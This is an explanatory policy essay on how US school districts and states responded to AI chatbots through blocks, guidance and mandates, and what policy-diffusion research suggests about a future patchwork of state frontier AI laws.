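# What school responses to AI chatbots predict about a patchwork of frontier AI rules

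## Who makes the rules for chatbots in schools and for frontier AI

A generative AI chatbot is a program that writes answers, essays or code in reply to typed requests. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which seven in ten teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Some school authorities blocked chatbots, some issued advice, some supplied students with a chatbot, and many set no rule.

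Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build at great expense and which run products like ChatGPT. Governments have begun to write rules for those companies, and in the United States the states have written most of these rules. States and districts responded differently to chatbots in classrooms, and they may also differ over frontier AI, leaving the country with a patchwork of rules. Testing that idea requires knowing who makes each kind of rule, whom it binds, and what would count as a patchwork.

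### Who governs American schools

Education in the United States is "primarily a State and local responsibility", according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Federal Role in Education*. State legislatures pass the education laws, and school districts, most of them under an elected board, run the schools. NCES, the federal office for education statistics, counted 13,303 regular districts in the 2023-24 school year, plus 4,212 independent agencies for charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate outside the regular districts.

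The federal government has little control over those who make chatbot rules for schools. About 90% of the money for local public schools comes from non-federal sources, mostly states and localities, according to Brookings' *What does the US Department of Education do*. State lawmakers and local boards also largely determine what schools teach (Education Week, 2024). The U.S. Code forbids federal officials to use grants under the main federal schools law to control a school's curriculum, or to make a grant depend on a state's adopting particular instructional content. Tying those grants to a compulsory AI course would conflict with that prohibition. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers a federal condition on what a district's web filter allows, since a filter is not plainly curriculum.

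So far the federal government has mostly encouraged AI in schools. An April 2025 executive order set up a White House task force on AI education and a national student competition, and prioritized AI training for teachers, according to the Education Commission of the States, which answers policy questions for state officials.

Below the district, teachers also make rules, and theirs often matter most to a student. The policy in Orange County, Florida, a district of over 200,000 students, lets students use AI for research, forbids them to hand in graded work that AI produced, and leaves the rest to teachers. Mills Rodrigo found many districts doing something similar.

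### Blocking, guidance, templates and mandates

Blocking a chatbot means stopping it from loading on school equipment. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district in the country, blocks generative AI tools for an estimated 378,000 students. According to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026), the district uses web-filtering software called Lightspeed, which sorts sites and apps into categories and stops district Chromebooks from opening anything in the AI category. Tablets have a comparable tool. The block does not apply to a student's own laptop unless the student signs in to a district profile on it. A district can also block a single product. Boulder Valley, in Colorado, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices because of an adult mode and a group-chat feature that staff could not monitor, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026).

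A school ban on AI covers less than the word "ban" suggests. Google Search now shows an AI-written summary by default, and Klein (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Los Angeles told students not to interact with it. Translation apps and programs that read text aloud may also use generative AI. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that districts announcing a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that will write a student's essay or solve a math problem. Two districts that both report a ban may therefore have blocked quite different tools. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, calls it lazy to conclude that nobody should try to restrict AI, and argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

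Banning AI in schools is also separate from filtering it. *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use* (Rajaee, 2026) reports that the school board in Frederick County, Maryland, voted 6-1 to forbid students in every grade from using AI. A vote like that makes using AI an offense, but it takes software to make it difficult.

Guidance is nonbinding advice, typically from a state education department to its districts. An Illinois law requires the state board of education to publish guidance on AI by July 2026, but districts don't have to follow it. Districts write similar documents for their own schools, and some of these are harder to distinguish from rules. Chicago's guidebook encourages students to treat approved tools as a "co-pilot" and to double-check the output, which is advice. The *AI Guidebook* from Houston Independent School District (ISD) also sets out principles, but it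 includes a section on monitoring and a list of vetted tools, and the list works much like a rule.

Ohio law requires the state's education department to produce a template policy, so a district with no time to draft its own can start from the state's version. Private firms also help with drafting. One New York company, AI for Education, has worked on the guidelines of more than 40 districts.

Tennessee requires every school board to adopt a policy on AI in teaching and assignments. Maryland's districts had until fall 2026 to set theirs, according to WTOP's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* (2026). Virginia requires each board to adopt and enforce policies consistent with the state's guidance, which makes that guidance nearly binding. Some states require only that districts have guidelines, while others prescribe what goes in them (Vilcarino, *Students Are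 Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?*, 2026). A mandate that requires only guidelines ensures that a policy exists and very little else. Maryland's mandate did not stop Frederick County from forbidding AI outright.

### What a frontier AI rule is, and whom it binds

Most of what newspapers call AI legislation has little to do with frontier models. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. Those bills cover subjects as different as faked images, biased decision software and rogue AI systems. The primer sorts rules by whom they target, along a chain from chip makers through cloud providers and model developers to users of the finished product. Frontier AI rules target model developers, and only a handful of developers are at the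 top end. The primer names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Several US laws identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. Compute is easy to measure, but it is only a stand-in for how capable a model is. Curl and Rozenshtein warn, in discussing chip controls, that better algorithms may produce dangerous abilities with less compute, and the same worry applies to these laws.

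State frontier AI laws mostly require developers to disclose information. A developer must publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it tests its models for serious dangers and what it will do about them. It must also report safety incidents to the state, and it may have to protect employees who raise concerns. Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. As with Tennessee's school mandate, the state requires someone to write a policy and leaves much of the content to them. A single statewide law can therefore still produce as many different policies as there are bodies that must write one.

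School chatbot rules and frontier AI rules differ in who must obey them. A school rule binds students, teachers and district staff, but not OpenAI, which only loses some users when Los Angeles turns on a filter. A frontier AI rule binds the company that makes the model, and that company sells the same model in every state. Thousands of rule-makers each govern their own schools, while the few rule-makers for frontier AI all regulate the same few companies.

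The federal government is also more willing to control states here. An executive order of December 2025 aims to restrict state AI laws that conflict with White House policy. According to the Education Commission of the States, the order creates a task force to challenge such laws and encourages agencies to consider withholding grants from states that pass them. Overriding state law outright, which lawyers call preemption, ordinarily takes an act of Congress.

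### What counts as a patchwork

A patchwork is a set of rules on one subject that differ between jurisdictions in whether a rule exists, what it covers, how strict it is, what legal force it has, or when it takes effect.

School rules show each kind of difference. Two Florida districts differ in whether a policy exists. Orange County has an AI policy, while Miami-Dade's school board asked its superintendent for guidance in August 2025 and none had appeared in public a year later, although high-school students there already had Google's chatbot, Gemini. State laws differ in subject matter. Nevada prohibits public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers, while Tennessee's law concerns teaching and assignments, so the two barely overlap. Bans differ in strictness, with New York City's covering elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles's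 covering everybody. Illinois and Tennessee differ in legal force, since Illinois offers advice and Tennessee imposes an obligation.

Unlike the other differences between states, a difference in timing can disappear by itself. Tennessee told its districts to adopt AI policies in 2024, and Idaho did so in 2026. For two years only Tennessee had such a rule, but now both states do.

Since the five respects can change separately, a single count is misleading. If every state passed a law that only required districts to have an AI policy, the states would look much more alike, but classrooms might look less alike, because thousands of boards that had no rule would each write their own. Anyone making a claim about a patchwork has to say which respect they mean and whether they are comparing states or districts.

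People who complain about patchworks also tend to conflate four different things. The mildest is that rules differ from place to place, which may not bother anyone. A student in Houston, for example, only has to follow one district's rules.

Conflict is the severe case, where two rules apply to the same person and no one can obey both. In a hypothetical example, one state requires a developer to publish its safety tests in full and another forbids publication on security grounds. Disclosure duties probably seldom contradict each other in this way.

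Cumulative burden arises when someone can obey every rule, but at a cost. A company with two different deadlines for reporting the same incident can satisfy both states by meeting the shorter one, so rules that differ only in strictness cost little more than the strictest alone. The cost builds up when rules differ in kind, and the company has to work with several definitions of an incident, several forms and several sets of officials. Large firms can bear this cost more easily, and Curl and Rozenshtein think extensive testing requirements could concentrate the market for this reason.

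A gap is the absence of any rule. In an Education Week survey from late 2025, 73% of educators said their district had no districtwide AI initiative. The figure only roughly indicates how common gaps are, because an initiative is not the same as a rule. Matt Alonzo, who teaches math and computer science in St. Louis, told Vilcarino that without clear direction, teachers and students turn to general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, whose age limits exclude some students.

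Gaps in the rules probably matter less for frontier AI than for schools, at least where the rules require developers to publish information. A child in a district without a policy gains nothing from a neighboring district's policy. But once a developer publishes a safety framework because one state requires it, people in every state can read it, and it describes the same model they use. A map showing many states without rules would therefore make their residents seem worse off than they are, though they would still lack a state official who can sue.

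### Two awkward cases

Ohio and Tennessee come close to having the same rule with different enforcement. Both require school districts to adopt an AI policy, but Tennessee's boards must also report the policy, and how they will enforce it, to the state education department. The Education Commission's entry for Ohio lists no such duty. Tennessee officials can therefore see which boards have done nothing. This is a difference in legal force if legal force includes a law's own provisions for checking compliance and punishing violations.

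A harder case is one where the laws are identical on paper, as when a state copies California's law word for word, including the attorney general's power to sue, but then elects an attorney general who never sues. It is better to call this uniform law with uneven enforcement and not count it as a patchwork. No two jurisdictions enforce a law equally vigorously, so if uneven enforcement were enough, every forecast of a patchwork would automatically come true and be uninformative. The difference in enforcement still matters, since a developer would certainly notice it, and Curl and Rozenshtein are right that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may create an "illusion of oversight".

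The other case is two neighboring school districts, Houston and Katy. Houston's district has a partnership with OpenAI that gives students and teachers ChatGPT Edu, a version for education. Students under 14 may use only pre-approved tools, for class assignments and under supervision, and older students need a parent's consent and a teacher's permission. Katy, just outside the city, bars generative AI tools through sixth grade, though ABC13 Houston's *Katy ISD sets new framework on artificial intelligence use in classrooms* (2026) quotes an assistant superintendent there who promises that students "will learn how to use AI". The two districts' rules differ in strictness, most of all for young children. This is a patchwork within one state, but the rules only vary and don't conflict. A family that moves between the districts has to adjust, but nobody has to follow both sets of rules at once.

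Houston's deal with OpenAI is a contract, but it works almost like a rule because the district governs its own classrooms, and giving students a chatbot permits them to use it. Frontier AI has no real equivalent. A state that buys a model for its own offices doesn't decide what the developer owes anyone else, so Curl and Rozenshtein list government purchasing among the alternatives to regulation.

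How similar governments' rules become depends partly on how governments influence each other. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. This usually happens in four ways. In learning, a government adopts a policy because evidence from elsewhere suggests it works. In emulation, it adopts a policy because respected peers or bodies have it, whatever the results. In competition, it adopts or avoids a policy to keep or win business, residents or money. In coercion, it adopts a policy because a higher government or a funder requires it or pays for it.

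States, districts and foreign governments all had to respond to chatbots in schools before anyone knew which responses worked. Do their responses support a forecast of how much frontier AI rules will differ between jurisdictions, in which of the five respects, and whether the differences will be harmless or will cause conflict, burden and gaps?

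## How policies spread between governments that do not know what works

Political scientists have measured how policies spread between American states since the 1960s. Jack Walker's 1969 study, a model for later research, covered 88 state programs. Walker counted a program as an innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, even if many other states already had it. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), he borrowed this idea from research on how new farming technology spreads among farmers, and thought the decision to adopt a policy mattered at least as much as later changes to it.

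Counting first adoptions shows whether a rule exists and when it began, but not its coverage, strictness or legal force, which are also needed to forecast a patchwork. Most later research has the same limitation, so a finding that a policy "spread" to thirty states could describe thirty quite different laws.

Walker also looked for groups of states that adopted policies in a similar order, to see whether policies spread through regions. Some early studies, including Walker's, found that certain places regularly adopted policies early, and that these places were larger, wealthier and more cosmopolitan. Other political scientists disagreed, finding that a state's readiness to innovate depended on the issue and the period. Neither finding explains why one state follows another.

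### The yearly chance that a state adopts

Before 1990, researchers tended to explain a state's adoption of a policy either by its own politics and economy or by its neighbors' example, and rarely tested both at once. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, tested both in one equation. New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1964, and 27 states had one by 1986. Berry and Berry's data set has one row per state per year, and they removed each state after the year it adopted a lottery because it could not adopt again. New Hampshire therefore has a single row. About 3% of the roughly 900 rows record an adoption.

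The quantity to explain is the hazard, meaning the chance that a state adopts this year given that it has not adopted already. In its usual form the model is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bX + cN)))

X is a trait of the state and N is the number of its peers that have already adopted. The term a sets the chance of adoption when X and N are both zero, b measures how much the state's own trait matters, and c measures how much the peers matter. The formula converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Berry and Berry used a probit, a slightly different curve that behaves much the same way.

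In an invented example, the policy is state guidance on chatbots, X is 1 if the education department has staff to write it and 0 if not, a is −4, b is 1 and c is 0.5. A state with no staff and no adopting peers has a total of −4, which gives a 1.8% chance of adopting each year. Staff raise the total to −3 and the chance to 4.7%. If four peers then adopt, the total becomes −1 and the chance 26.9%. Over five years at those rates, a state with staff has about a 22% chance of adopting if no peers have adopted and about 79% if four have. If c were zero, peers would make no difference, and if c were negative, adopting peers would lower the state's chance.

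In this example, four peers add 22 points to the yearly chance of adoption for a state with staff, but only 10 points for a state without. Berry and Berry found the same pattern in real lottery adoptions. In an election year, with the state's finances in poor shape, the chance of adoption rose from 2.1% with no adopting neighbors to 30% with six. In the year after an election, with middling finances, it rose only from 0.1% to 6.5%. They read this as support for the theory that outside examples matter most to governments that already have a motive to act. That is plausible, but they concede in a footnote that the shape of the curve guarantees some interaction of this kind, so the numbers are weaker evidence for the theory than they look.

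A researcher who chooses the wrong governments as peers can miss even widespread policy diffusion. Berry and Berry counted states that share a border as peers, which makes sense for lotteries because people can drive across the line to buy a ticket. Other policies may spread between states run by the same party. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of voter identification laws, which Republican-controlled states might copy from each other. For school guidance, the relevant peers might be states whose officials attend the same meetings.

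The model is also better at explaining past adoptions than at forecasting. In *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, Connor and Clauset (2018) collected 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national. They tried to predict which ones would, using 40 facts about each policy and its early adopters, such as the adopters' wealth, ideology and region. Their predictions were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "no". On average, about 25 states had adopted a policy before the federal government did, but the number was spread almost evenly from one to 49. The running count of adoptions helped them predict when a policy would go national, but knowing who adopted first helped very little. The identity of the early states may therefore be a poor guide to the future of AI rules.

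### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

A positive c means that adoption by a state's peers is associated with adoption by the state. But c alone doesn't identify the cause, because learning, emulation and competition can all produce this association, and so can coercion if a higher government is pressuring all the states at once.

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate the mechanisms by replacing the single N with a different measure for each. They studied the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and three kinds of antismoking law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and rules that made it harder for teenagers to buy cigarettes. The table shows what they looked for and what they found when they tested each mechanism alone. Odds here are the chance that a city adopts a law divided by the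 chance that it does not.

| Mechanism | Observable sign | Change in a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already under the same kind of local law | 49% higher for each extra 10 points |
| Competition | People living in cities within ten miles that lack the law, relative to the city's own population | 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase |
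| Emulation | The nearest bigger city already has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | The state has passed a similar law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | The state has barred local laws on the subject | 94% lower |

When Shipan and Volden put all the measures into one equation, the effect of emulating a bigger neighbor fell to roughly 58% higher odds of adoption, because much of what had looked like copying one city was learning from many. Two years after the neighbor's law, the effect had halved again, to about 28%, barely distinguishable from zero. The effects of learning and competition lost less than a quarter of their strength. This is what one would expect if the mechanisms are real. A council that wants to resemble the big city next door acts quickly or moves on to something else, whereas evidence stays useful, and a restaurant owner's fear of losing customers to the next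 town lasts as long as that town allows smoking.

A bigger neighbor's law also had more influence on smaller cities. It raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Large cities learned more from others' experience, presumably because they have staff to study it. If school districts behave like cities, which is a guess that could be tested, small districts should copy their neighbors more than large ones do and study the results of other districts' policies less.

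The competition result concerns places that fear losing business by being strict. Pressure can instead favor stricter rules when a company sells one product everywhere, since a strict rule in one large market may then determine what the company sells in the others.

Coercion can spread a policy or suppress it, depending on what the higher government wants. Shipan and Volden found fewer local laws after a state acted, since the state had made them redundant or illegal. But the threat of losing highway money pushed states into adopting lower speed limits and higher drinking ages. A mandate like Tennessee's, which requires every school board to write an AI policy, should produce a cluster of adoptions just before a deadline. Even a law meant to stop local rules can prompt a rush of them. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before the state barred new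 ones, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

The study's weak point is that it measures learning by how many people already live under a law. That number reflects the opportunity to learn but does not measure what anyone learned. Shipan and Volden defend the measure by arguing that antismoking laws turned out well, since few cities repealed them and health research found that they reduced smoking without hurting restaurants. They admit that without such evidence it would be much harder to tell what cities learn from each other's experiments. In the first months of 2023 no school district had a record of results from its chatbot rules, so a count of earlier adopters could at most have shown that a rule was popular.

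Sociologists have studied the same subject in organizations generally. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field grow alike even as their managers try to change them. They named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organization. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what works, or are unsure what they are trying to achieve, copy an organization that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train together and carry the same ideas from job to job.

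The mimetic kind is close to emulation, but the table leaves out the normative kind, in which two superintendents with the same training and professional association may write the same policy without either copying the other. Policies would then be similar within professional networks, regardless of borders or how well the policies work. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Concerns* (Adams, Rodgers and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to school AI policy in California, Texas, Florida and New York. It finds the states converging with federal guidance in some ways and diverging in others, and treats that guidance as a shared reference point, which is normative pressure more than coercion.

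### When sensible copying goes wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that careful people can have good reasons to copy others under uncertainty and still all end up with the wrong answer. It defines a cascade as a situation in which it is best to follow those who went before, whatever one's own information suggests.

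Three imaginary school districts, Ashby, Burton and Colby, decide in that order whether to allow or block chatbots. One choice is better for all three, and at the outset each choice is equally likely to be the better one. Each district has private evidence, perhaps from a trial in a few classrooms, that points to the better choice 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier districts decided but not their evidence.

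Ashby decides first, so it follows the only evidence it has, which is its own. Burton can work out Ashby's evidence from Ashby's decision. If Burton's own evidence agrees, Burton makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and Burton chooses at random.

Suppose allowing chatbots is in fact better. There are three possible outcomes for the pair:

- Both allow: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
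- Both block: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195
- They split: (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.21

If Colby sees that both districts blocked, it can calculate that the odds are 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, that blocking is right. Suppose Colby's own trial went well, which is evidence for allowing. Evidence that is right 70% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 7 to 3, bringing them down to about 1.3 to 1. Blocking still has a 57% probability of being right, so Colby blocks too. Other districts can't infer the result of its trial from this decision, because Colby would have blocked either way. Every later district is therefore in the same position and also blocks, whatever the result of its own trial.

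If Ashby and Burton choose differently, Colby infers that their evidence conflicted and decides as if it were the first district. The chance that a sequence ends up wrong is therefore 0.195 for the first pair, plus 0.21 × 0.195 for the second pair, and so on, which adds up to 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or 24.7%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten districts is about 0.04%.

A district that relied only on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time. Following earlier districts lowers that rate only slightly, and the thousandth district is as likely to be wrong as the twentieth. If thirty districts had instead pooled their trials and gone with the majority, tossing a coin for a tie, they would have been wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

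A prominent early mover has influence out of proportion to what it knows, which can make matters worse. If Ashby's evidence were right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Burton would have reason to defer at once. Every later decision would then rest on Ashby's single trial and be wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and his coauthors point out that, for this reason, later deciders may be better off if the first is slightly less well informed than they are.

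Cascades also break easily. A thousand districts may have blocked chatbots, but their agreement contains only the information from the first two. Suppose someone publishes a study that favors allowing chatbots and is right 65% of the time, which makes it weaker evidence than any single district's trial. The odds in favor of blocking drop from 3 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, and the next district whose own trial went well will allow chatbots. Uniformity that rests on penalties or on the convenience of matching others is different, because it usually gets harder to break as more people join. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later once people decided it tasted worse. A cascade could end in a sudden reversal like this after modest news, but people simply finding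 out that they disliked the corn would also explain it.

More public evidence generally helps. In one set of calculations, with evidence that is right 75% of the time, the chance of settling on the correct choice rose from 81% with no public releases to 98% with an average of ten releases per thousand deciders. But a very noisy announcement before anyone has acted can leave some later deciders worse off, because it can stop early deciders from revealing what they know.

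School districts fit the cascade model imperfectly. They can see more than each other's decisions, because districts publish memos and hold public meetings, and board members explain their votes. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues contrast the cascade with a world in which everyone sees the evidence behind earlier choices and people eventually settle on the right one. Rules also vary in strictness, so a district's choice reveals more than a yes or no would. The right policy may differ between districts, in which case a district should discount its neighbor's example from the start. And the model fixes the order of decisions, while a real district can wait to see how other districts' policies turn out.

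Given these objections, the 25% figure should be treated as an illustration, not an estimate of how often school districts get things wrong. The mechanism still applies to the extent that officials pay more attention to what others did than to why. A headline that a big district has banned ChatGPT reaches more people than the memo explaining the ban.

### Separate learning that looks like copying

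All of this assumes that governments influence each other, which may not be true. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared two versions of a model in which governments choose policies without at first knowing their benefits and can revise the choice later. In one version, governments learn only from their own experience. In the other, they also learn from their neighbors' experiments. The two versions give such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments solving their own problems independently, a point Adam (2015) restates.

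School guidance on chatbots could appear to spread from state to state even if no state copied another. ChatGPT reached every state at the same time. If fifty education departments then wrote guidance with no contact at all, and most took about eighteen months, a few took six and a few took thirty, the running total would climb slowly, then fast, then slowly again. This is the S-shaped curve that textbooks treat as the mark of a spreading policy. Neighboring states with similar budgets and politics would tend to finish at similar times, so a map would also show regional clusters.

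The hazard model can produce the same error. Suppose every state's yearly chance of acting is 2% in the first year, 10% in the second and 30% in the third, purely because the problem is becoming more obvious. About one state adopts in the first year, five in the second and thirteen in the third. The number of earlier adopters, N, is zero, one and six at the start of those years. The chance of adopting rises with N, so the equation gives a positive c even though no state has influenced another.

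The standard fix is to include a separate term for each year, as Shipan and Volden did, to absorb whatever affected all states at once. But if N is the national count of earlier adopters, it is practically the same for every state in a given year, so its effect can't be separated from the year's. N therefore has to differ between states, for instance by counting only neighbors or states governed by the same party. Even then, peers may adopt the same policy because they are alike rather than because they influence each other. Berry and Berry argue that controlling for a state's own traits should make a false neighbor effect disappear, but this should work only for traits that researchers have measured.

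Volden and his coauthors wrote that decades of study had produced little systematic evidence that governments learn from one another. Gilardi (2010) thought this perhaps too gloomy, but agreed that the evidence is usually too ambiguous to separate learning from competition and emulation. Adoption dates alone will rarely show which of the three caused a policy to spread, so better evidence has to come from the content of policies and from how officials react to events.

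Text reuse is the most direct evidence of contact. If two states' guidance documents share whole sentences, the states are very unlikely to have drafted them independently. One may have copied the other, or both may have used a template from the same nonprofit or consultant, which is still diffusion, but from a different source. It is hard to tell from shared text why a state borrowed it, since the state may have studied the policy's results or been in a hurry.

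The text and citations in state school guidance are the best evidence of where that guidance came from. Citations show whom officials looked at, or at least wanted to be seen looking at. Citing another state's test scores suggests learning, while only listing respected states that have acted looks more like emulation. But drafters can add citations later to justify a decision already made, and the absence of citations is also hard to interpret.

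The order in which governments adopt a policy helps identify why they adopted it when the mechanisms predict different orders. Under emulation, a government follows a larger or more admired one, quickly or not at all. Under competition, it follows places close enough to take its business. If governments solve the problem separately, those with greater need or capacity, such as a state with an earlier cheating scandal or more staff, move first whatever their neighbors do. A large state is often both better staffed and more admired, so the predictions overlap.

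The clearest test of why a policy spreads is how governments respond to its results. A government that is learning should become more likely to adopt a policy after it works for a neighbor and less likely after it fails. One that emulates should respond almost the same way to either result, and one that learns only from its own classrooms should not react to the neighbor at all. A cascade would reverse after modest public evidence, even from a place no one admires. Diffusion is also distinct from convergence, as Gilardi (2016) notes. A state that decides against a ban after watching its neighbor's fail has been influenced as much as a state that copies the ban, but its rules end up different from its neighbor's.

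The test requires somebody to measure the results before other governments decide. If a district bans a chatbot in January and lifts the ban in May without measuring its effects, neighboring districts can learn that the policy was unpopular or hard to enforce, but not whether it was good for students.

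## Early movers: the first bans and the first state guidance

School districts were the first to restrict chatbots. Los Angeles and Seattle both blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. State education departments were the first to issue guidance, beginning with Oregon in August 2023. Legislatures acted last, with Illinois passing a law in 2023 that set up a study and Tennessee passing one in 2024 that required districts to write policies. Neither state was among the first to publish guidance, so a state that was early to act in one way was not necessarily early in another.

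### The first blocks

Los Angeles Unified blocked ChatGPT on every district network and device, according to *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, a round-up of large districts by the education news site Chalkbeat. The district said it wanted to protect academic honesty while it weighed the tool's risks and benefits.

New York City, the largest school district, confirmed on January 3, 2023 that it had blocked ChatGPT, which had come out five weeks earlier. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reported that the block covered the education department's devices and networks, and that schools could request access to study the technology. A spokesperson cited harm to student learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the content.

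Seattle Public Schools blocked ChatGPT on student devices but never on staff devices, according to the television station KGW and *AI Tools*, the district's page for staff and families. A spokesman overstated the block when he told the technology news site GeekWire that in December the district had blocked ChatGPT and other "cheating tools" on "all school devices". Seattle did go further than most by also blocking six other AI writing sites, according to Ta and West (2023) in *Should schools ban or integrate generative AI in the classroom?*

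The Baltimore block was in Baltimore County, whose schools are separate from the city's. A county spokesperson told Chalkbeat that the county had not made or changed any policy because of ChatGPT, but had blocked the site on student devices and browsers "earlier in the school year". Oakland, California, blocked ChatGPT the same winter. PACE, a California education research center, links that block to fear of cheating.

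Later accounts often put these events in the wrong order. Ta and West call New York the first school system to block ChatGPT, and Tech Policy Press places Seattle's block after those in New York and Los Angeles, though Seattle's spokesman dated it to December. Baltimore County's block is dated only to "earlier in the school year," which could mean any time from November 30 onward, so it may have come before Los Angeles's. Nobody can say for certain which district was first, because districts can change a web filter without a vote or a public document. The dates come from what spokespeople told reporters weeks later.

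A district that blocked ChatGPT in December cannot have been copying New York's announcement in January, so at least some of the early bans were separate reactions to the same product. New York may have influenced later bans. BestColleges' *These Schools and Colleges Have Banned Chat GPT and Similar AI Tools* (2023) listed 18 American districts by late March, including Anchorage (February 7) and Charleston County, South Carolina (February 9). The list must be incomplete, since small districts get few calls from reporters, but 18 is a tiny share of the country's districts.

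Cheating was the most common reason officials gave, but a school filter does little to prevent it. Students could still open ChatGPT on a phone or a home computer, as O'Brien (2023) pointed out that week in *Schools declare war against a new tech tool*. Experts who spoke to Klein (2023) for *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* made the same objection. Mary Beth Hertz, a Philadelphia teacher, also compared blocking to "playing whack-a-mole", since another tool would soon appear, and noted that the students who lost access altogether would mostly be those without a device or internet connection at home.

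A filter is better suited to the narrower purpose of controlling what children see on equipment the school is responsible for. Fairfax County, Virginia, gave this reason, citing the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law that ties some internet subsidies to filtering. Austin, Texas, cited both child safety and academic integrity. Many officials were probably just keeping an unfamiliar tool off their own networks while they decided what to think of it, which is roughly the reason Los Angeles gave.

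### The first state guidance

For the first eight months, districts had no official advice from their states. The Center on Reinventing Public Education (CRPE), a research group at Arizona State University, looked for state guidance in August 2023 and found none. It then wrote to all 51 state education departments, counting the District of Columbia's. By that fall, according to CRPE's *AI Is Already Disrupting Education* (2023), two had published guidance, 11 were working on it and 21 had no plans to publish any. The other 17 did not reply and had published nothing.

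Oregon's Digital Learning team released the first guidance, also in August 2023, just before the first full school year with ChatGPT. The team wrote in the Oregon Department of Education's *ODE Digital Learning Fall 2023 Newsletter* (2023) that teachers and students were already using these tools and that many Oregon districts were drafting their own rules. Beth Blumenstein, the department's interim director of digital learning, told LA School Report that educators had also asked the department for help. The current edition of the department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in K-12 Classrooms* (2023) credits five people and a group of administrators who run Canvas, software many schools use to manage courses. Much of the document concerns equity, such as bias in the tools and unequal access to them. A companion document helps districts write policies.

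California published its guidance in September. Katherine Goyette, the education department's computer science coordinator, helped write it, according to Tech & Learning's *4 Lessons From California's Teaching with AI Guidance*. The department had held a public panel on AI in May 2023, and its coordinator had been meeting regularly with computer science teachers' groups, according to the California Department of Education's *2023 AI Guidance* (2023). The guidance opens with a notice that no one is obliged to follow it.

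West Virginia was the third state to issue guidance, in January 2024. Officials from several parts of its education department wrote it, drawing on a toolkit from TeachAI, a project by a group of nonprofits. In an interview for *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here's How One State Crafted It* (Klein, 2024), Erika Klose, the state's director of academic support, said companies would soon be marketing AI products to county districts, which needed to know that existing rules on cheating and student privacy already applied. She also said it is easier to update guidance when a problem comes up than to start from nothing, and she called the document "Version 1.0".

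North Carolina announced its guidebook days later, on January 16, and said it was the fourth state to issue guidance, according to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *NCDPI releases guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2024). The state superintendent, Catherine Truitt, told EdNC that she wanted students to be ready for the technology and to become innovators in computer science. Two weeks later, the department's chief information officer and a digital learning specialist briefed state lawmakers (Wrenn and McBride, *Student Device, Home Connectivity, and K12 Artificial Intelligence Guidance Updates*, 2024). Washington's education department also published guidance in January, which cautioned teachers against software that tries to detect AI writing, according to Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*.

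*State Outlines Guidance for Different Levels of AI Use in Classrooms* (Klein, 2024) reported that by then most experts were advising schools not to ban AI, and none of these states told its districts to ban it. Early district restrictions and early state guidance therefore went in opposite directions, even within California, where Los Angeles and Oakland had both blocked ChatGPT months before the state's education department encouraged teachers to help students use such tools critically.

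### The first laws

The 2023 Illinois act created a task force to study generative AI and report back. It may be the earliest state law in this field, but it required nothing of schools.

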